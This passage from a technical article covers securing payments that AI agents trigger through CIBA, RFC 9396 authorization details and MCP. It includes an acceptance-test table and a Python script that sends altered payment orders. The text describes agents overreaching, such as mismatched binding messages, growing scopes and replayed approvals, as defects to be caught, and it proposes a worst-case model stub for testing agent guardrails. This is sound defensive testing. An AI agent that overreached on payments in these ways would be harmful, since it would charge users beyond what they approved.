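The 20-character limit on the message comes from Transmit Security's *Backchannel authentication*, which describes a service that seems designed for logins. The service's only scopes are "openid", "email", "phone" and "offline_access", so a client can't request a payment. The client can still tell the user more than 20 characters allow, because a separate field lets it write the text of the SMS or email that contains the approval link. Auth0's *Back-Channel Login* requires a message but gives no maximum length.

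The limits differ because the standard doesn't set one. In the working-group issue *CIBA*, an implementer asked for explicit limits and guessed that real messages would have ten characters or fewer. Another participant replied that the length would probably depend on the implementation. A related issue, *binding_message uses possibly undefined "plain text" term*, asked whether the message could contain Japanese characters and suggested that a server should reject a message it can't display.

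Rejecting a message that is too long is much safer than shortening it. If a server cut "Pay Merchant A EUR 1235" to 20 characters, the user would read "Pay Merchant A EUR 1".

A binding message that fits may still not reach the payment API. Okta's *Include the binding message used in CIBA flows in the tokens* explains that Okta's tokens contain neither the message nor the `auth_req_id` by default. An administrator can add both with a hook that runs when Okta creates the token. In Okta's instructions, the client sends custom parameters when it polls. If the hook copies the message from those parameters, the agent could send different text from what the user saw.

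### Support in the Model Context Protocol

A bank may also want to offer payments to agents as a tool in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Authorization* (2026, 28 July revision) does not list RFC 9396 or CIBA among the standards it builds on. It expresses permissions as scopes, and its authorization flow opens a browser.

If a token lacks a required scope, the server identifies the missing scope, and the client should request it along with all the scopes it requested before. This preserves the permissions the user has already granted, but it also tends to expand the agent's access. Once an agent has requested a "payments" scope, it will include that scope in later requests for unrelated tools.

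MCP also forbids servers from accepting or passing on tokens meant for another service, so a travel company's MCP server can't forward the user's approved payment token to her bank. Either the bank's own MCP server has to run the payment check, or conventional code running alongside the agent has to make the CIBA request and call the payment API outside MCP.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists two official authorization extensions, but neither covers a user's approval of a single action. One is for programs that act without a user, and the other lets a company's identity system manage access for its employees. Descope writes that an MCP working group is discussing CIBA, but that mainstream clients such as Claude Desktop, Cursor and ChatGPT don't support it natively.

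The Model Context Protocol project has made a little more progress on structured permissions. In June 2026, it listed an active working group on fine-grained authorization that covered Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), though the group's charter was still pending. The project has since archived its authorization subgroups and moved their topics into one interest group. That group's charter includes Rich Authorization Requests and hints about which permission a client lacks. The group can only give feedback on proposals, which the project's maintainers accept or reject.

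*Out-of-Band, Just-in-time Auth for MCP*, a talk scheduled for 10 June in Bengaluru (Dissanayaka, 2026; MCP Dev Summit, 2026), proposes making CIBA an optional extension for clients that can keep a secret. The proposal would sensibly require these clients to use polling, a stored ID token to identify the user, and a binding message.

But the proposal puts the details in the wrong place. Its sample request names a file inside the scope, `drive.file.read:Q3Report.xlsx`, which works for one file but has the same problem as `pay:45:EUR:MerchantA`. In its hotel example, an agent asks whether to upgrade a guest's room for $75 a night, and the price appears only in the binding message. Dissanayaka suggests signing the message to prevent tampering, but a signature wouldn't make the hotel's server charge $75.

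Other proposals check each tool call against a policy. The OpenID Foundation's *COAZ* (2026) defines how an MCP tool can pass its parameters to a policy service that uses AuthZEN, the foundation's standard interface for policy decisions. A companion draft covers approvals. In an example from the foundation, an agent attempts a large vendor payment, and the policy service replies that someone could approve it. After a manager approves the payment, the service evaluates the policy again before the payment goes ahead. *Least Privilege MCP Tool Calls* describes both this kind of check and the alternative, in which the agent sends a Rich Authorization Request to the authorization server.

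### The acceptance test

Whichever product a bank chooses, it can find the most serious defects by sending a short series of requests in a test environment. Unless the table lists a different value, each request uses the single-payment type, EUR 123.50, Merchant A's IBAN, the scope "openid" and the code K7QF.

| Request sent | Correct response | Defect shown by any other response |
|---|---|---|
| An approval request with the extra field `"priority": "high"` | `invalid_authorization_details`, and no prompt on the phone | The server doesn't check requests against the type definition |
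| A normal approval request, which the user approves | The token response and the payment API's copy both contain every field | The server dropped some or all of the details |
| A payment order with a token that has no details | Refusal | The payment API accepts general permissions |
| An order for EUR 1,235.00 | Refusal, after which the approved order still works | The API doesn't compare the amount, or a wrong order uses up the approval |
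| An order for EUR 123.50 to another IBAN | The same | The API doesn't compare the payee, or a wrong order uses up the approval |
| The approved order, sent twice | The same payment number both times, and one debit | The bank doesn't record that it has used the approval |
| Twenty copies of the approved order at once | One payment number and one debit | The check and the record aren't atomic |
| The approved order, then a token refresh and the same order again | No refresh token, or no second debit | The record belongs to the token instead of the approval |
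| An approval request with the scope "openid payments" | `invalid_scope`, or a token without "payments" | The agent's client can get permission for any payment |
| The message "Pay Merchant A 123.50" with details for EUR 1,235.00 | `invalid_binding_message`, and no prompt | The client can put its own description of the payment on the screen |
| A request that nobody answers, with a tap on "Approve" after it expires | `expired_token`, and the late tap has no effect | An old request can still produce a token |
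| A request that the user declines | `access_denied`, and no token on any later poll | The user's refusal isn't final |

A server can fail the mismatched-message test and still comply with CIBA. In an email quoted in *Openid-specs-mobile-profile Digest, Vol 269, Issue 1* (Siva, 2021), Ryo Ito pointed out that the specification doesn't define how far the server has to validate the message, and he proposed extra parameters to make validation mandatory. A bank should therefore write its own validation rule into the contract with its supplier.

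Without a gateway, Auth0 would fail the unknown-field test because it validates only the type. Descope's sample server would fail its equivalent of the changed-payee test, in which the tester gets approval to read one file and then sends the token with the path of another.

### Running it with a script

A script is a better tester here than a language model because it sends the same wrong order every time. A model may refuse to send the altered order or may correct the amount, and the payment would then be correct even if the bank had no check.

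The polling loop in Descope's hook is a useful starting point. For Auth0, the client library in Debian's *back_channel_login.py* already accepts `authorization_details`. A version for any CIBA server could look like this:

```python
import json, time, requests
from concurrent.futures import ThreadPoolExecutor
from decimal import Decimal

def get_token(details, scope="openid", message="K7QF"):
    r = requests.post(BC_AUTHORIZE, auth=CLIENT, data={
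        "scope": scope,
        "login_hint": TEST_USER,
        "binding_message": message,
        "authorization_details": json.dumps(details)})
    reply = r.json()
    if r.status_code != 200:
        return reply
    interval = reply.get("interval", 5)
    deadline = time.time() + reply["expires_in"] + 30
    while time.time() < deadline:
        time.sleep(interval)
        result = requests.post(TOKEN, auth=CLIENT, data={
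            "grant_type": "urn:openid:params:grant-type:ciba",
            "auth_req_id": reply["auth_req_id"]}).json()
        if result.get("error") == "slow_down":
            interval += 5
        elif result.get("error") != "authorization_pending":
            return result
    return {"error": "request never expired"}

def send_order(token, changes={}):
    return requests.post(PAYMENTS, json={**APPROVED_ORDER, **changes},
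                         headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + token})
```

The changed amount, the changed payee and the simultaneous orders can share one approval:

```python
token = get_token([PAYMENT])["access_token"]

wrong_amount = {"instructedAmount": {"amount": "1235.00", "currency": "EUR"}}
wrong_payee = {"creditorAccount": {"iban": OTHER_TEST_IBAN}}
for change in (wrong_amount, wrong_payee):
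    assert send_order(token, change).status_code in (401, 403)

with ThreadPoolExecutor(20) as pool:
    replies = list(pool.map(lambda _: send_order(token), range(20)))

assert len({r.json()["payment_id"] for r in replies}) == 1
assert ledger_debits(APPROVED_ORDER["reference"]) == [Decimal("123.50")]
```

After sending the altered orders, the script has to send the approved order with the same token, and that order has to succeed. Otherwise, an API that refused everything, perhaps because the token had expired, would pass the test.

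If the bank uses DPoP, the script must sign a new proof for each call. If it reuses one proof for all 20 orders, the API could reject 19 of them because the proof was repeated, and the test would not show whether the record of used approvals works.

The last line reads the test bank's ledger because a faulty API could return one payment number and still debit the account twice. Each run needs a new invoice number, or the check will count the previous run's payment. A race between orders may not show up every time, so the tester should repeat this part many times and send orders through different servers. Even then, it's worth confirming that the database allows only one row per approval.

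The tests also need something to answer the approval prompts. With Auth0, the bank could use the Guardian kit to write a small test app that records the details it receives, then approves or declines as instructed. A person should still look at the real approval screen at least once for each authorization details type, because the test app can't check whether the amount is readable or the IBAN is cut off.

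The script replaces the whole agent, so it doesn't test the software around the model. To test that software, the developer can replace only the model with a few lines of code that always make the worst choice. After a refusal, for example, this code requests payment of Invoice 2041 again, and the software should block the request before it reaches the bank.

### What certification covers

The OpenID Foundation also has a certification programme, in which a supplier runs the foundation's test suite on its own product and submits the results. Each certificate applies to a particular profile, so a bank should ask which profile and version the supplier tested. A certificate for ordinary OpenID Connect logins doesn't cover CIBA.

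Conformance tests check whether a product follows the specification, mainly in the format and order of its messages. In the working-group discussion *should auth_req_id have limits on allowable characters?*, a participant asked whether a test for CIBA clients should include an identifier containing ÿ, to catch clients that mishandle character encoding. The acceptance tests for expired and declined requests are the closest to conformance tests, because CIBA defines the errors for both cases.

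Most of the others depend on the bank's own rules. A general test suite doesn't include the rules that "priority" isn't a field of single-payment-v1 and that the bank allows one payment per approval. A certificate for the authorization server also doesn't cover the payment API, which may come from another supplier.

Descope's sample code has two faults. When the server replies `slow_down`, the hook adds two seconds to its polling interval, but CIBA requires at least five. A conformance test for clients could catch this fault, which at worst causes some unnecessary traffic. The code is also missing a check on the file path. This is far more serious, but no CIBA test would catch it because CIBA has no rules about files.
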